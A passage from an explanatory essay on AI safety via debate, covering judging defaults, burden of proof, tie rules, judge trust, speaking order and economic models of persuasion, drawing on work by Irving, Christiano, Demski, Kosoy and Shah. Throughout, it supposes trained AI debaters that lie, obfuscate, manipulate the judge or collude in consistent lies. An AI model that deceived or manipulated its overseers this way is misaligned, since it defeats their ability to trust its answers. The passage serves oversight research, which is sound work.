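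The default can also depend on what a debater claims, regardless of which debater claims it. Suppose the question is whether there is a prime between 24 and 28, and the judge can test only one number. The true answer is no. Alice can't prove this with one test, and if she says yes, Bob can't refute her with one test, so all three defaults in the table give a tie. Now suppose that whoever says yes must name a prime in the range or lose. If Alice says yes, the judge tests the number she names and finds that it isn't prime, so she loses. If she says no, Bob has to name a prime, and he can't. For the range from 20 to 24, where the true answer is yes, Alice wins by naming 23, and if she says no, Bob wins by naming it. Under this rule, telling the truth is strictly best for Alice in both ranges.

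Putting the burden of proof on the debater who claims that something exists works because the evidence is easy to produce if it exists. Someone who claims that there is a prime in a short range can find it, while someone who denies it would have to check every number. If Alice correctly said that there was a prime but nobody could find it, she would lose under this rule. Irving and colleagues also put the burden on a debater who admits ignorance. The judge should reward Alice for saying that a question is too hard to answer only if she successfully argues that it is, since otherwise she could say so every time.

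### The rules of the 2019 OpenAI team

The 2018 paper left most of this to the judge's common sense. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people and had to write the rules down, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup*. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

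At first the debaters wrote freely, which did not work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered, and a default about unanswered points is of little use if they can't identify those points.

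The team therefore made objections an explicit part of the game. In each round, the debaters simultaneously write short arguments of two to four claims each, then write objections to each other's arguments. The debater receiving an objection either concedes it, which adds it to that debater's argument, or challenges it. If any objections are challenged, the next round is about one of them, and whoever wins that round wins the game. To be conservative, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one. The rounds continue until they reach a fixed depth limit or nobody challenges anything. The judge then decides whether the claim in the last round is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection.

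Both debaters have to argue for something as well as attack the other side. Barnes and colleagues had noticed that the dishonest debater often did well by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this argument than when they made their own case. So with human judges, having Bob only point out flaws may put the truth at a disadvantage, even though that is all he needs to do in the prime-counting game.

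The rules also let a debater question a copy of the opponent taken from the moment when the opponent made a claim. The copy can't adapt its answer to what happened later, though human debaters can only approximate this. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, and supports this with a count of two primes "between 5 and 10". That count is right only if the range includes 5, but then 5 has been counted twice, because it also belongs to the lower half. The honest debater asks the copy what "between" means. The copy answers that the range starts above 5, which makes the count of two false. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two ranges overlap. The question stops the dishonest debater from choosing whichever meaning suits the objection, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw.

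The judges were told to assume that each debater is trying to convince them and that at least one of the two never lies or misleads. So if both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can take it as true, and a debater whom the judge catches lying should lose. If the debate ends early because nobody has challenged an objection, the judge should assume that they would more likely than not have accepted any conceded objection after a debate about it. The judge should also assume that the debaters have left out no obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted. If one debater makes an argument and the other cannot show a flaw in it, the argument counts as correct, which puts the team's rules in the first row of the table.

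Barnes and colleagues admit that the assumption of at least one honest debater is false when both are lying, but they argue that it doesn't have to be true. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, then optimal play is honest, whatever the judge would do with two liars. They worry more about training, where both debaters may usually lie at the start. If the judge never rewards one liar for lying less than the other, the debaters may have no way to learn honesty.

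They are also "pretty sure" that the instruction about conceded objections is wrong. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning. The dishonest debater, with a 10% chance, gains by raising any objection that would win a debate more than 10% of the time, so he raises one that would win 20% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, her chance falls to 80%. If conceding would lower her chance only to 85%, she should concede. But the judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although a debate would have led the judge to reject it four times out of five. If the judge gives a concession this much weight, conceding may lower her chance by more than the ten points she would lose by challenging, and then she should have challenged. How the judge should read a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on how the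 judge reads it, and the team did not resolve this circularity.

A dishonest debater may also delay or confuse the debate to force a draw. The table assumes that the debate's length fixes what Alice can prove and Bob can refute, but a debater who wastes time can leave too little for Alice to prove a truth or Bob to refute a lie. If unresolved debates count as draws, every opening is then worth ½. A dishonest debater can instead make an obfuscated argument, a long or confusing case whose flaw the honest debater cannot find. It wins outright if unrefuted arguments count as correct.

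### A debater who says nothing checkable

The team also has a good reason for its default, which becomes clear if the judge drops it. In July 2020, AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected in an online discussion that nobody had specified a way of judging that rewards debaters for breaking their claims into smaller ones. He first considered a judge who votes for whichever side seems more likely to be right. This gives debaters little reason to learn good arguments, because an argument that doesn't change the judge's mind earns nothing. Catching the opponent in a lie doesn't help much either, since the lie may have nothing to do with the answer.

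He then tried a rule closer to the 2018 paper. The first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses, and if neither does, the judge votes honestly. Under this rule, the judge gives an unrefuted statement whatever weight it seems to deserve as evidence, rather than counting it as correct.

Demski tested the rule with an imaginary debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater says that the sum is 92 and gives no support. The second says that it is 91, and that the first half of the list adds up to 50 and the second half to 41. The first debater replies that this is a lie, again without support. The second protests that they are meant to break the sum into parts so that whoever is lying eventually gets caught, but no rule requires this. The debate is too short to add up the whole list in front of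 the judge, so the judge can't decide on the evidence alone. The judge expects whoever answers first to be honest, because that debater can pick the true answer, so the first debater wins with 92.

The judge's trust in the first debater causes other problems, but debaters would gain nothing from supporting their answers even without that trust. Each number the second debater gives is another claim that could be false, and none of them persuades a judge who can't check it. A debater who says only "92" gives the opponent nothing to attack. Any total, true or false, is then an opening that can't be refuted, because the refutation in the prime-counting game depends on Alice having to give counts for the halves.

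The opposite rule, under which any statement stands if the opponent doesn't answer it, would fix this, but Demski points out that it rewards whoever speaks last, since nobody can answer the final statement. The judge therefore has to give unanswered claims some weight, but less as the time left to answer them runs out.

### Christiano's rule, built up by length

Paul Christiano, who had worked on both the 2018 paper and the OpenAI rules, replied with a rule of this kind. When no steps are left, the judge gives a best guess from what the debaters have said. When N + 1 steps are left and nobody challenges anything, the judge gives the best answer assuming that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of N steps. If somebody challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement, and the judge decides the whole debate by the result. The weight of an unchallenged statement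 therefore depends on how well the opponent could have tested it.

Suppose Demski's list is 12, 9, 15, 14, 8, 11, 13 and 9, which adds up to 91. Alice has opened with 92, and two steps are left. Bob answers 91 and says that the first four numbers add up to 50 and the last four to 41. If Alice challenges neither sum, the judge assumes that Bob could have defended both, adds them, and rules for Bob. If she challenges the 50, the debate moves to the first four numbers, with one step left, and Bob splits their sum into 21 and 29. If she accepts these, the judge adds them and gets 50. If she challenges the 21, the judge adds 12 and 9 and gets 21. Alice loses in every case, but if she had opened with 91, she could have given the same splits herself. A debater who supports a claim now beats one who neither supports a claim nor challenges the other's support.

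With only one step left, the judge would assume only that Bob could have defended the 50 with no further debate, in front of someone who can't add four numbers. That is little reason to believe the 50. Christiano says a judge should not accept "X because Y and Z" at the end of a debate unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are self-evident. At that point, "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". This is his reply to the worry about last words. To address the same worry, Demski suggested ending debates at a random moment, so that every statement faces the same expected amount of further debate.

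When the available time can't settle a question, the values under Christiano's rule depend on the judge's guess. A provable truth is still worth 1 and a refutable lie 0. An unprovable truth is worth p and an unrefutable lie is worth q, where each is the chance that the judge guesses in that answer's favour. If p is greater than q, the rule does better than any default in the table, because it can make telling the truth strictly best even when Alice can't prove the truth and Bob can't refute the lie. If q is greater than p, Alice should lie whenever she has no provable truth, whereas under the table's defaults she would at worst be indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

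Christiano's rule also leaves open how much the judge should infer when a debater could have defended a statement for N steps. He calls this "basically the open research question" and hopes that the inference gets stronger as N grows. For the sum, the inference is as strong as possible, because every half is either right or wrong and further halving exposes any error. For a claim about physics or policy, two incompatible answers may both be defensible for N steps, and the rule doesn't specify what the judge should then conclude.

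The judge's assumption is also false at the start of training, when debaters can't yet defend true statements or expose false ones. Christiano thinks that even at the end of training, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to win by a significant margin by challenging. Judging everything on the last challenged statement is also a problem because a debater who has made a hopeless claim about the original question may still win if the debate moves to something else. Christiano said newer rules would return to the original question after the side debate, so that debaters would eventually be penalized for untenable claims. In practice, the team just asked judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable, and Christiano did not think a lack of precision was the main obstacle at the time.

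Demski later felt better about debate on questions where the debaters can explain the whole answer to the judge. In these debates, the debaters search for arguments that people would not have found, and each side guards against manipulation by the other. The judge doesn't have to trust a claim just because someone could have broken it down further. Restricting debate to these questions gives up much of what made the 2018 result powerful, since the judge can no longer rule on arguments too large to follow.

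### What economists infer from silence

Economists have worked for decades on a version of Christiano's open question, asking what a judge should conclude when an interested party could have produced evidence and did not. In most of their models, the parties can hold evidence back but cannot fake it. These models are therefore closer to the game with the hidden photograph, where the debaters can't lie about a pixel they reveal, than to a debate in ordinary language.

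The starting point is the unravelling argument. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods on a scale from 1 to 10. The seller of a 10 shows proof, so buyers know that a seller who shows none has a 9 at best. The seller of a 9 then gains by showing proof too, and the same reasoning repeats down the scale. In the end, buyers assume that a seller who shows no proof has goods of the worst quality, so the burden of proof falls entirely on the party who has the evidence.

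*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines how far competition between such parties can replace this kind of scepticism. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, but it is not generally enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the decision-maker to be sophisticated or well informed. Debaters in a zero-sum game have completely opposed interests, so this last result is encouraging for AI debate, as far as the analogy holds.

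Unravelling requires the judge to know that the silent party has the evidence. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies an arbitrator who must set the compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each side may or may not have learned a given fact, so a party may be silent because the fact is unfavourable or because it doesn't know the fact, and the unravelling argument no longer holds. Shin finds equilibria in which the arbitrator can follow a simple rule based on a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. This distribution depends on how well informed each side is, so the rule changes when the parties' information does.

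When the evidence is missing, the side that was more likely to have it should lose. Suppose a single fact is equally likely to favour Alice or Bob. Alice learns it 90% of the time and Bob 50% of the time, and each reveals it only if it helps their own case. If the fact favours Alice, both stay silent only when she hasn't learned it, which happens 10% of the time. If it favours Bob, both stay silent only when he hasn't learned it, which happens 50% of the time. So when both are silent, the chance that the fact favours Alice is 10 out of 60, or one in six. If both were equally likely to have learned the fact, the judge would learn nothing from their silence.

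A debater's burden of proof depends on whether it could have produced the evidence if it was right. This can differ greatly between two answers to the same question, even when the debaters are copies of the same model and know roughly the same things. In the question about a prime between 24 and 28, the debater arguing yes could almost certainly have named a prime if there were one, while the debater arguing no could never have proved its answer with one test. Failing to name a prime therefore counts strongly against yes. If the range had a billion billion numbers and the debaters could test only a few, that failure would count for very little.

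*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from allocating the burden of proof effectively, which lets the arbitrator draw information even from contests that look inconclusive. If this carries over to AI debate, a well-chosen default would break deadlocks and also make a debate that ends with no flaw shown evidence about the answer.

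None of these models limits how much the judge can take in, which is the main constraint in AI debate, but *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) does. A listener decides between two outcomes. Five aspects of the situation each favour one outcome or the other, and the right decision is the outcome that most of them favour. Two debaters know all five aspects, and each wants a different outcome. They can't lie, and the listener hears only two arguments in total, each revealing which outcome one aspect favours. The aim is to find the rule that leads to the fewest wrong decisions across the 32 possible situations.

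If one debater speaks alone and wins by presenting any two favourable aspects, the listener makes 10 mistakes. The best rule for a single speaker reduces this to 4. With two debaters, the best rule leads to 5 mistakes if they speak simultaneously, with one argument each, and 3 if one speaks and the other replies. Under one of the rules that lead to 3 mistakes, if the first debater presents aspect 1, the second wins only by replying with aspect 2. Replying with aspect 4 loses, although aspect 4 counts as much as aspect 2, because the listener infers from the omission of aspect 2 that it favours the first debater.

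People seem to draw conclusions from the evidence a debater leaves out. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate over which of two television channels was better, in which their opponent cites an expert's report favouring the other channel on Tuesday. The students could reply with an equally favourable report about their own channel on Wednesday or on Thursday, and 69% thought Wednesday was the better reply. Nothing about the programmes makes Wednesday more relevant, but a debater who skips it and cites Thursday seems to be hiding something.

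Glazer and Rubinstein mention another rule that makes no mistakes. The first debater lists three aspects that he says are in his favour, and the second wins only by showing that one of them is not. If the majority favours the first debater, he lists three that really are in his favour, and the second cannot refute any of them. Otherwise, at least one of the three is false, and the second exposes it. The first debater's claim therefore stands unless his opponent shows a flaw in it, and the listener checks at most one fact. This rule beats every two-argument rule under which the debaters can only present true evidence in their own favour, because proving a majority takes three facts and disproving a list of three takes one. Glazer and Rubinstein set it aside because their subject was how arguments and counterarguments relate. They also summarise a 1995 paper in which Lipman and Seppi argue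 that a listener can believe one party unless somebody refutes that party's claim, and that this needs only a little provable evidence.

Alice says which outcome the majority favours and lists three aspects in support, and Bob tries to refute one. Telling the truth is worth 1 to Alice and lying is worth 0, so her choice is easy. But as in the prime count, these values depend on how well Bob can find the false claim. If he has to pick one of the three at random, and the aspects are split three to two, Alice can lie with only one false item on her list, so the lie is worth ⅔.

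## Matching answers, speaking order and the judge's expectations

Once Alice has given the true answer, Bob has nothing to refute. Suppose Bali is the best destination, the judge can rank any two places correctly, and Alice opens with Bali. Bob can name a worse place and lose, or he can also say Bali. The 2018 rules allow both debaters to argue for the same thing. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage, because nobody can say in advance what counts as fooling a human, and because rewarding it would train debaters to deceive. But the judge still has to name a winner, and identical answers give the judge no basis for choosing.

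### Four rules for a tie

If Alice and Bob give the same answer, the win could go to Alice, to Bob or to the winner of a coin toss, or the rules could forbid Bob from repeating her answer. Under all four rules, Bob beats any opening other than Bali by saying Bali. The rules differ only in what happens when Alice opens with Bali.

| Tie rule | Bob's best reply to Bali | Value of opening with Bali | Value of any other opening |
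|---|---|---|---|
| Tie goes to Alice | Anything, since he loses regardless | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Bali | ½ | 0 |
| Tie goes to Bob | Bali | 0 | 0 |
| Bob must differ | Any worse place, and he loses | 1 | 0 |

If ties go to Bob, Alice has no reason to tell the truth. The other three rules make Bali her only good opening, but when the judge can make mistakes, its advantage over a lie depends on the rule. Suppose the most convincing lie beats the truth 20% of the time, whoever tells it. If ties go to Alice, or if Bob must differ, Bob responds to the truth with that lie, so Alice wins 80% of the time with the truth and 20% with the lie. If a coin toss settles ties, Bob does better to agree with the truth, since agreeing wins half the time. Alice then wins 50% of the time with the truth and still 20% with the lie. Her advantage from telling the truth falls from 60 percentage points to 30, and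 the coin toss halves it for any lie that wins less than half the time. But the coin toss also gives Bob a reason to be honest. He lies only if the lie would beat the truth more than half the time, whereas if ties go to Alice, he tells any lie that might win.

Forbidding Bob to repeat Alice's answer works only if there is a single best answer. If Alaska is just as good as Bali, Bob says Alaska and the judge still has to toss a coin. Someone also has to decide what counts as a different answer, because Bob could say "the island just east of Java", which is Bali. In a harder case from Demski, one debater answers a question about large-scale irrigation in terms of fluid mechanics and the other in terms of economic incentives. The judge may be unable to tell whether the answers conflict.

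### What debaters learn from agreeing

Demski objected that the coin toss, though it looks like the fairest rule, gives no training signal. When both debaters say Bali, the toss decides the reward whatever they argue, so neither has any reason to look for flaws in the other's case. This would be harmless if debaters agreed only on true answers. But they are usually copies of one network, so they are likely to agree from the start of training, including on their mistakes.

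Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on AI safety, replied that a shared mistake is not an equilibrium, because if both copies say Alaska, the first to try Bali will win. That is right in theory, but a network has to try the better answer before it can learn from it. Suppose it says Alaska 99% of the time and Bali 1%. Two copies then give different answers in only about 2% of debates, and they learn nothing from the other 98%. Even when they differ, the copy that says Bali has to defend it to win, and it may not yet have learned how.

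In the comments on Demski's later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that two debaters who answer at the same time should both be honest. Demski had assumed that they would vary their answers at random to avoid a match, because a match rules out a win. He accepted that a debater would rather draw than lose, but he still doubted that the worse answer always loses. If whoever speaks last wins, the debate may be a draw on average whatever the answers were. Honesty would then be an equilibrium, but neither debater would lose anything on average by giving a worse answer.

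Agreement also causes trouble at the end of training, when honest debaters may forget how to expose lies. A rule that rewards Bob for agreeing makes this more likely because it removes the lies they would practise on. Irving and colleagues mention one remedy, training against opponents saved from earlier stages. The first version of AlphaGo did this, but later versions did not.

If Bob must differ, or if ties go to Alice, debates continue to contain lies and the debaters stay in practice. But the network practises deception when it plays Bob, which Irving and colleagues were glad to avoid, and the same network plays Alice. Developers would also lose a possible safeguard. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a hypothetical tool that could look inside a neural network and detect when it is working out how to mislead people. Developers would want to penalise the network whenever that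 happened, but under these rules they would penalise Bob for doing his job in every debate in which Alice told the truth.

### A judge who trusts Alice

If Bob must give a different answer from Alice, or if Alice wins ties, the judge has good reason to believe her before hearing any arguments, as in Demski's imaginary debate about a sum. Demski worries that this reason undermines itself.

Suppose Alice has told the truth in 95% of past debates, and the judge votes for whichever side seems more likely to be right. The judge starts at odds of 19 to 1 in her favour. This time she opens with a lie, and Bob produces evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up if her answer is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 1.9 to 1, so the judge is still about 66% sure of Alice and votes for her. To win, Bob would have needed evidence more than 19 times as likely to turn up if her answer is false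 as if it is true.

Some initial trust from the judge can help the first debater, though, because Bob can also make a misleading case against a true answer. Suppose his best case against the truth shifts the judge's odds by a factor of 2, and his best case against the lie shifts them by a factor of 10. Which openings win then depends on how much the judge trusts her at the start.

| Trust in Alice before the debate | Belief in a true opening afterwards | Belief in a false opening afterwards | Openings that win |
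|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 9% | Neither |
| 80% | 67% | 29% | Only the truth |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | Both |

With these numbers, only the truth wins while the judge's trust is between about 67% and 91%. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might work but wanted to see the argument, and this example shows why one is hard to give. While trust stays in that range, Alice does best by always being honest, so a judge who learns from experience comes to trust her more. Once trust passes 91%, the lie wins too, and Alice no longer has a reason to prefer the truth. She can then lie in up to one debate in eleven and still keep the judge's trust high enough for every lie to win.

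If training has gone well, Alice never lies, so the judge also has no experience of what it means when Bob exposes a lie. Demski concluded that voting for the more likely side gives poor feedback late in training as well as at the start.

The worry applies to evidence that is strong but not conclusive. In the prime-counting game, if Alice's answer is wrong, she loses once the judge has tested the last number, however much the judge trusts her. A rule that a debater loses once the opponent exposes a flaw has the same effect, because the judge then rules on the flaw instead of deciding who is more likely to be right. Trust is a problem on questions of policy, history or medicine, where Bob can weaken an answer without refuting it.

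One experiment gives an idea of how much trust Alice might earn. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied open debate, in which one debater (Alice) picks an answer and the other (Bob) has to defend the opposite. The debater with the choice, a Gemini 1.5 Pro model, was right on 88% of questions about a text that the judge could not see, 84% of questions without such a text, and 71% of questions involving images. A judge who knew this would need evidence of more than 7 to 1, 5 to 1 and 2.4 to 1 respectively before ruling against it. But the results don't test Demski's worry, because the judges could not have been biased by such knowledge. The researchers ran debates with fixed sides and worked out afterwards which debater had the side that the model would have chosen. They suggest that future work let both debaters choose freely,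 even if they choose the same answer.

### Making the answers differ

Shah proposed the simplest fix for matching answers, which is to draw again until the two copies give different answers, or to move on to another question. A person or an automated model can check whether two answers match. Since neither debater answers first, the judge starts at 50% for each answer, and evidence of 10 to 1 against a lie lowers the judge's probability that it is true to 9%.

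If we go on to another question, the network gets no training on questions where its copies share a mistake. Drawing again on the same question avoids this but may take a long time. If a copy gives the true answer once in a thousand tries and the same wrong answer otherwise, it takes about 500 pairs of draws to get one debate. Shah thought that training is probably finished if nearly all answers match, but Demski pointed out that copies of one network may match just as often at the beginning of training.

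Shah then suggested two standard techniques. Developers can deliberately pick differing answers and correct the results for how unlikely the network was to give them, or they can reward the network for variety and phase out the reward during training. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work, but he had noticed that pushing the answers apart may push both of them away from the truth. If the reward leaves each copy giving the true answer half the time, and wrong answers rarely match, then about a third of the debates with differing answers contain no true answer.

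Another of Demski's ideas is to keep the order of answers but hide it from the judge, who then can't favor Alice's answer for coming first. But the debaters know the order, and Alice gains by revealing it. She might argue that Bob's answer looks like one chosen to be close to hers. She would have better proof if the debaters could inspect each other's internal processing. Irving and colleagues recommended this kind of access because it makes deliberate lies trivial to discover, even if not to refute. A developer who gives debaters this access can't also hide the order of the answers.

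Kosoy had always pictured a debate over a yes-or-no question, with one debater arguing each side. If the rules assign the sides, the answers can't match and the judge has no reason to favour either debater. Economists who study debate often begin from the same arrangement. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, notes that people set up such contests even between parties with no stake in either side. He asks which rule for choosing the winner leads to the better decision when each party only wants to win.

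The drawback is that Alice no longer has an opening answer, as in Theorem 1, and the user has to see who wins. If she picks her side, she has an opening answer again, but Bob is left with the opposite side, and the judge has the same reason to trust her as before unless the rules hide who picked. Demski also passed on Misha Yagudin's criticism that questions that look yes-or-no seldom are. The right response to many of them is "it depends" or "both are wrong", and a debate between two fixed sides can turn into an argument about what the question means.

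The most radical repair, which Demski attributed to Scott Garrabrant, drops the shared question. Each side defends its own claim and criticises the other side's, and the judge decides which side did better. The two claims can be unrelated, so they almost never match. Demski thought this solved his problem completely. After training, the user would have to get answers indirectly, for example by asking the system to defend the claim that the user should follow the first suggestion in its defence. Shah replied that two answers to the same question are easier to compare, though not always easy. If one side defends a sum and the other a forecast, the sum may win because it is easier to demonstrate, even if both claims are true.

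### Rewards based on probabilities

Kosoy's other proposals change how the judge scores the debate. In one, the judge states a probability p₁ that Alice's answer is correct and a probability p₂ that Bob's is. Alice's reward is p₁ − p₂ and Bob's is p₂ − p₁, so the game remains zero-sum. Suppose the judge ends up giving Bali 0.8 and Alaska 0.1. If Alice opens with Alaska and Bob replies with Bali, she earns −0.7. If she opens with Bali, she earns 0, because Bob's best reply is to repeat it. This scoring ranks the two openings in the same order as the coin toss does, but a tie gives her 0 instead of ½.

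Graded scores have the advantage of rewarding small changes in the judge's belief. An argument that raises the judge's belief in Bali from 0.3 to 0.4 earns a tenth of a point even if it doesn't change the verdict. Irving and colleagues had proposed graded scores for a different reason. If only the verdict counts, a debater who is losing has nothing to lose by taking risks. Suppose the judge gives Bob's answer a probability of 0.3, and a misleading argument has a 40% chance of raising it to 0.6 and a 60% chance of being exposed by Alice, which would drop it to 0. If only the verdict counts, the trick raises Bob's chance of winning from zero to 40%. With graded scores, it lowers the judge's average belief in his answer from 0.3 to 0.24, so he is better off without it. The human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also gave a probability to each answer, so people can at least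 do what the proposal requires.

Rewarding probability would favour vague answers. "Bali or Alaska" is at least as likely to be correct as "Bali", and "somewhere warm" may be even more likely, so the judge would have to mark down answers for being vague. Debaters who agree still have no reason to criticise each other. Kosoy also saw that as the answers improve, the judge may get used to giving high scores and go back to trusting answers without examining the arguments.

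Her scheme with four agents is meant to prevent this. A1 and A2 only give answers, and B1 and B2 only argue, B1 for A1's answer and B2 for A2's. A coin toss that only A1 and A2 can see makes one of them the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent's reward is the judge's final probability for the proponent's answer, and the opponent's reward is minus that probability. B1 receives p₁ − p₂ and B2 receives p₂ − p₁, as before.

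The proponent wants to give the answer that will hold up best. The opponent gains by offering a plausible rival that draws the judge's belief away from the proponent's answer, which repeating that answer would not do. B1 and B2 can inspect each other's processing but not that of A1 and A2, so neither can prove to the judge which answer came from the proponent. The judge starts at 50%, and the two answers rarely match. After training, the user asks for the proponent's answer.

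In theory, this deals with both the missing training signal and the judge's trust, but it doesn't get rid of lying, because the opponent still has to mislead and B1 and B2 have to defend false answers half the time. It also works only while the judge can't recognise an opponent's answer by its style. If opponents tend to give answers that are a little too neat, the judge will learn to spot them and will again trust the proponent's answer more than its arguments justify.

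### Letting Bob concede

All these repairs still have one debater argue against the truth. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* instead proposes a scoring rule under which Bob does best to concede. The judge assesses each new statement as though nobody will answer it. If a debater's statement seems to defeat the previous one, that debater gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no points. After each turn, the debate ends with probability p.

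Suppose Alice has told the truth and Bob replies with a convincing lie, which gains him 1 point. The debate ends there with probability p. Otherwise, Alice exposes the lie and he loses 2 points. His expected score from lying is therefore 1 − 2(1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so he concedes. If he lost only 1 point, as in a zero-sum game, his expected score would be p, and he would always gain a little on average by lying.

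Shah found a problem with the same calculation. Suppose Alice opens with a lie. Bob can gain 1 point by refuting it, but if Alice has more than an even chance of answering his refutation with another convincing lie, he expects to do worse by refuting than by conceding. He therefore concedes, and the false opening stands. Demski called this "really bad" and later added to the essay that he had given little argument for preferring scores that don't sum to zero. Irving and colleagues had warned against such scores in 2018, since debaters who can both gain might tell consistent lies together.

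*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a version of this idea. One model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it, so the critic never has to attack a correct answer, and both can win or both can lose. On three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct ones about as often as before. On the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and judges tended to report its objections without checking them. The models weren't trained to win, so the experiment can't show whether a critic would learn to approve false solutions that the judge is likely to accept.

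### Who speaks first

Even when the answers differ, one debater argues first and the other gets the last word. Irving and colleagues expected that this might help either side, and their experiment with handwritten digits gives an example. Two debaters claim different digits and take turns revealing single pixels of the image. The judge, an image classifier, sees only the revealed pixels. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

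| Pixels revealed | Liar commits to a digit in advance | Honest debater goes first | Honest debater goes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |

Going second is better in every row, and Irving and colleagues explain why with an argument about copying. Suppose the honest debater has a plan that always wins a six-pixel game when she goes first. Her first pixel is fixed, her second depends on the liar's first, and her third depends on the liar's first two. If she goes second, she can follow the same plan by ignoring the liar's latest pixel each turn. The judge sees the same six pixels as if the honest debater had gone first, but not their order, so she still wins the debate. Going second therefore can't be worse. The argument leaves open what happens if the liar has already revealed the pixel her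 plan calls for.

Copying works here because a pixel means the same thing whenever a debater reveals it. Most arguments in ordinary language reply to something, so their meaning depends on when they are made. An opening answer doesn't reply to anything, so it is much like a pixel. When Alice says Bali and Bob then says Bali too, he is copying a winning first move, and the tie rule determines what he gains by it.

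The table also shows that commitment matters more than speaking order. The advantage of going second is 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar can change the story along the way, but only about 3 when the liar can't. Fixing both answers at the start therefore removes most of that advantage, at least in this game.

Irving and colleagues list three remedies for the remaining asymmetry between the debaters. The debaters can make their statements at the same time, which makes the game symmetric but possibly noisier and harder to learn. They can debate each question twice, reversing the order the second time. The judge then decides who did better overall, but has to read twice as much. Or the disadvantaged debater can receive bonus points, like the 6.5 points the second player gets in Go. Bonus points require the judge to give graded scores, though win-or-lose verdicts can work if they are random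 enough that their average approximates a score.

Researchers now commonly use the first remedy. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at once in each round, then swapped the order in which the judge saw the arguments. They chose this format because of earlier evidence that judges favour whoever speaks second, although Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and turn-by-turn debate. Swapping works only if neither argument replies to the other within the round. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* explains that swapping would make a turn-by-turn debate incoherent. The copying argument has the same limit.

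These remedies make the game fair to both debaters, but they don't necessarily reward a true opening. Suppose ties go to the second speaker, and Alice and Bob debate the vacation question twice, each opening once. Each wins when the other opens, so they win one debate each. But neither has a reason to open with Bali, because the opener loses whatever answer they give.

Bonus points can change which openings win. Suppose the judge scores debates from −1 to 1 and, because Bob has the last word, Alice gets −0.1 for the truth and −0.3 for a lie, so she loses with both. A bonus of 0.2 makes the truth win while the lie still loses, but a bonus of 0.4 makes both win. The judge's trust in Alice acts as an unintended bonus that grows with her record.

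Irving and colleagues point out that a first-mover advantage would at least show up in the results. They suggest that people might notice if a debater learned to manipulate the judge, because it would start to win every time it went first. But if ties go to Alice, or if Bob must give a different answer, an honest Alice with a good judge also wins nearly every time, so her record would look the same as a manipulator's. If a coin toss decides ties, honest debaters each win about half their debates, so a long winning streak for Alice would be a reason to investigate.

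## Questions too long or too lopsided to settle

Many debates will stop before the debaters have said everything that matters. Kovařík and Carey built a simple model of such debates, called feature debate, in which one can calculate the best opening answer exactly and see how far it is from the truth.

### A debate about facts

In the model, the world is a long list of facts, each with a value between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no fact has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Both debaters know every fact. The judge knows only the probability of each possible world, called the judge's prior. The game has five steps.

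1. The judge asks a question whose true answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the facts. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.
2. The debaters choose their answers at the same time. Each answer is also a number between 0 and 1.
3. A random draw decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns revealing one new fact each, until each has revealed N facts.
4. The judge averages the true answer over all the worlds that fit the revealed facts, weighted by the prior. This average is the judge's final belief.
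5. Each debater scores the distance from the judge's belief to the opponent's answer, minus the distance from the belief to its own.

For example, if the judge ends at 0.7, and Alice said 0.9 and Bob 0.4, Alice scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and Bob scores −0.1. The debaters can't lie about facts in this model, because the judge could check a disputed fact and penalise the liar. The judge treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring that each debater chose them to help its case.

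The prior replaces the simple judge defaults discussed earlier. If the debaters reveal nothing relevant, the judge's belief doesn't change, and the debater whose answer was closer to that belief wins.

### The interval of best answers

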